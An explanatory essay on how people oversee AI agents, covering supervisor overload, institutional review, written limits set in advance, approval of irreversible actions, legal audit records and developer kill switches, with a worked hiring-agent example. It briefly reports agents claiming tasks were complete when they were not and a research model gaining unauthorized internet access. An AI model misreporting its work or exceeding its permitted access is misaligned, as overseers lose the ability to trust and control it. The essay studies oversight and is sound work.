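Remote supervision can fail when many vehicles need help at once. If one supervisor covers 30 cars, and each needs two minutes of help every ten hours, the supervisor has an average of six minutes of work an hour. But if a storm stops all 30 cars together, the last one waits almost an hour. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation, and that the backlog contributed to congestion.

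Hiring would be harder to regulate this way. Regulators can compare a self-driving car's crash record with those of human drivers, but an employer has no record of which applicants it was wrong to reject.

### Testing the supervision first

After surveying 41 government policies, Green proposed a system of institutional oversight that would require evidence about the human overseers as well as the algorithm. A public agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that research supports its planned form of human oversight. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

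This would reverse the usual order for our employer. Before relying on someone to catch the agent's mistakes in 18 seconds, it would have to show that she could. AESIA's forced-error test could provide the evidence. If she missed most of the planted errors, the employer would have to change her job or stop using the agent.

This is probably the best protection against oversight that exists only on paper, but it is slow, and the evidence goes out of date when the model changes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore reasonably calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works. Private companies also have no obvious equivalent to the public review, so a regulator or works council would have to take that role.

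### Limits set in advance

Baum and Laux suspected that supervising fast AI agents before they act would stay workable. They develop this idea with two co-authors in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). They argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing overall results can reveal harm too late. They propose that a person write down the terms on which the agent works, let it act, inspect what it did and revise the terms.

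The terms cover the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a case to a person. A new employee would learn much of this from colleagues and could ask when in doubt, but an agent can't be relied on to learn it that way, so somebody has to state it explicitly.

In one example, an agent manages a professor's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor would never have accepted that pattern, but she couldn't have seen it from any single refusal. Once she sees it, she can tell the agent to protect time for students.

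Baum and colleagues identify four ways this can go wrong. In hiring, the manager may forget to tell the agent how to treat career breaks. The provider's software may be unable to turn that instruction into something the agent can follow. The agent may have the instruction but not follow it, or nobody may read the weekly results. The employer would be accountable for the manager's omission and the unread results, and the provider for the other two failures.

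The person in charge "answers for" the agent in the sense that she owes an explanation to anyone it harms within her area of responsibility, even if nobody was at fault. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. This is fairer than leaving the employee in a moral crumple zone, but it doesn't settle who pays compensation.

The paper argues that this approach is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, as a complement to human intervention. But a cautious lawyer might advise an employer to write as little as possible, because nobody yet knows whether an employer that writes detailed terms for a high-risk agent has "substantially modified" it and so become its provider.

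The terms could also become mere paperwork, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. They cite tests in which live agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't, and conclude that current systems don't appear to meet their conditions. They would postpone high-risk uses until systems do. Their account also covers only an individual in charge of one or more agents, so a company would first have to decide who that person is. The account needs further work to cover chains of agents with several people in charge.

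### Approval for what nobody can undo

A company can reserve human review for actions that it couldn't reverse, which could make approvals rare enough for reviewers to think about them. Anthropic sampled nearly one million agent actions, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a coding agent that took 1,000 actions a day would need approval eight times a day. ExxonMobil's scheme already takes reversibility into account.

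Somebody still has to classify the actions, and actions that look harmless separately can cause harm together. Deleting an old backup may look harmless while the database exists, as may changing the database while the backup exists, but an agent that does both could lose all the data. The safer rule is to ask whether the company could still recover after the whole sequence.

The rule helps less with the hiring agent, because nearly all the agent's work leads to a rejection. An employer can withdraw a rejection letter with an apology only until somebody else has the job. If the employer counted every rejection as irreversible, the employee would again have to give 400 approvals a day. The employer could instead make the rejections reversible by holding the letters for a week.

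### Records that can settle a dispute

Suppose a rejected applicant sues, and the employer's log shows that an employee clicked "approve" at 14:03. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that such a log can't establish whether the employee was able to intervene. The record would also have to show whether the employee had the authority to stop the rejection at that moment, and how long was left before it took effect.

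More generally, a record has to identify events in legally relevant terms and show how they are connected. In Janssen's example, one agent in a bank is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to traders. A plain log would show nothing wrong, because each action is permitted. Only a record of where each message's content came from could reveal that secrets had leaked. In our employer's case, such a record could reveal whether an applicant's health information had reached the ranking agent.

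The argument is logically convincing, but Janssen hasn't yet run his planned experiment comparing how well experts answer such questions from different kinds of record. He also stresses that a suitable record may still be false or incomplete. His criterion covers findings about particular events, so it excludes discrimination across many applicants, which takes statistics to show. Records mainly help the employer and its overseer show later what the overseer was really able to do, and they don't prevent harm as it happens.

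### A stop button at the developer

Developers also build their own ways to halt a model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in late September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Thirty-five seconds is quick for an organisation, but an agent that acts every two seconds could take 17 more steps in that time. The delay before anyone gives the order probably matters more, because someone has to notice the problem and be willing to interrupt expensive work. OpenAI's strongest models also test the containment continually, which may help to find weaknesses before they cause an accident.

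This mechanism protects against a dangerous model inside the laboratory, but it wouldn't suit a customer's mistake. If a developer shut down the model behind our employer's hiring agent, the letter-writing tool, the coding agent and thousands of other companies' products would stop too. The decision to shut down a model also belongs to the developer. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 contains no such requirement.

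### Two designs for the hiring agent

The employer in our example could follow Canada's rule for Level III, under which a person makes every final decision, or it could set limits in advance. Canada's questionnaire might well put the agent at a lower level, as it did with Knockri, but Level III is the more useful comparison. Under the second option, the agent would follow written limits, decide most cases alone, and send the employee the 40 closest calls each day. A manager would check the limits against the results every week.

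| | A person decides every case | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | A misread CV, if the reviewer is alert | Breaches of the limits, and patterns across many applicants |
| Costs | 100 hours a week, at three minutes per applicant | About 15 hours a week: ten for close cases and perhaps five for inspection |
| Misses | Patterns too slight to notice one CV at a time, and biases the reviewers share with the agent | A good applicant whom the agent confidently rejects without breaching a limit |

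The difference shows up if the agent penalises career breaks. Suppose one applicant in ten has had a break, and the agent keeps 5 per cent of them but 10 per cent of everyone else. On a typical day it would keep two of the 40 applicants with breaks, whereas with equal treatment it would keep about four. Even then, it would keep two or fewer by chance on more than one day in five. Three reviewers sharing the work would each see about 13 of these applicants and have little reason to suspect anything.

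Over a week, the agent would keep ten of 200, when equal treatment would give about 20. A gap that large would occur by chance in only about one week in 100, so the manager would have good reason to investigate. But she would notice the gap only if she thought to compare people with and without career breaks. She would also miss the one candidate whose unusual career the agent misread, a mistake that a patient reviewer might have caught.

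Neither design is clearly better at protecting applicants, and the cheaper one has a legal problem in the EU. The employer would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR for the rejections nobody reviewed, and Article 14 of the AI Act would require a way for someone to reverse individual results. Holding the letters until after the weekly check would make rejections easier to reverse and let the manager reconsider the applicants with career breaks before the job was filled.
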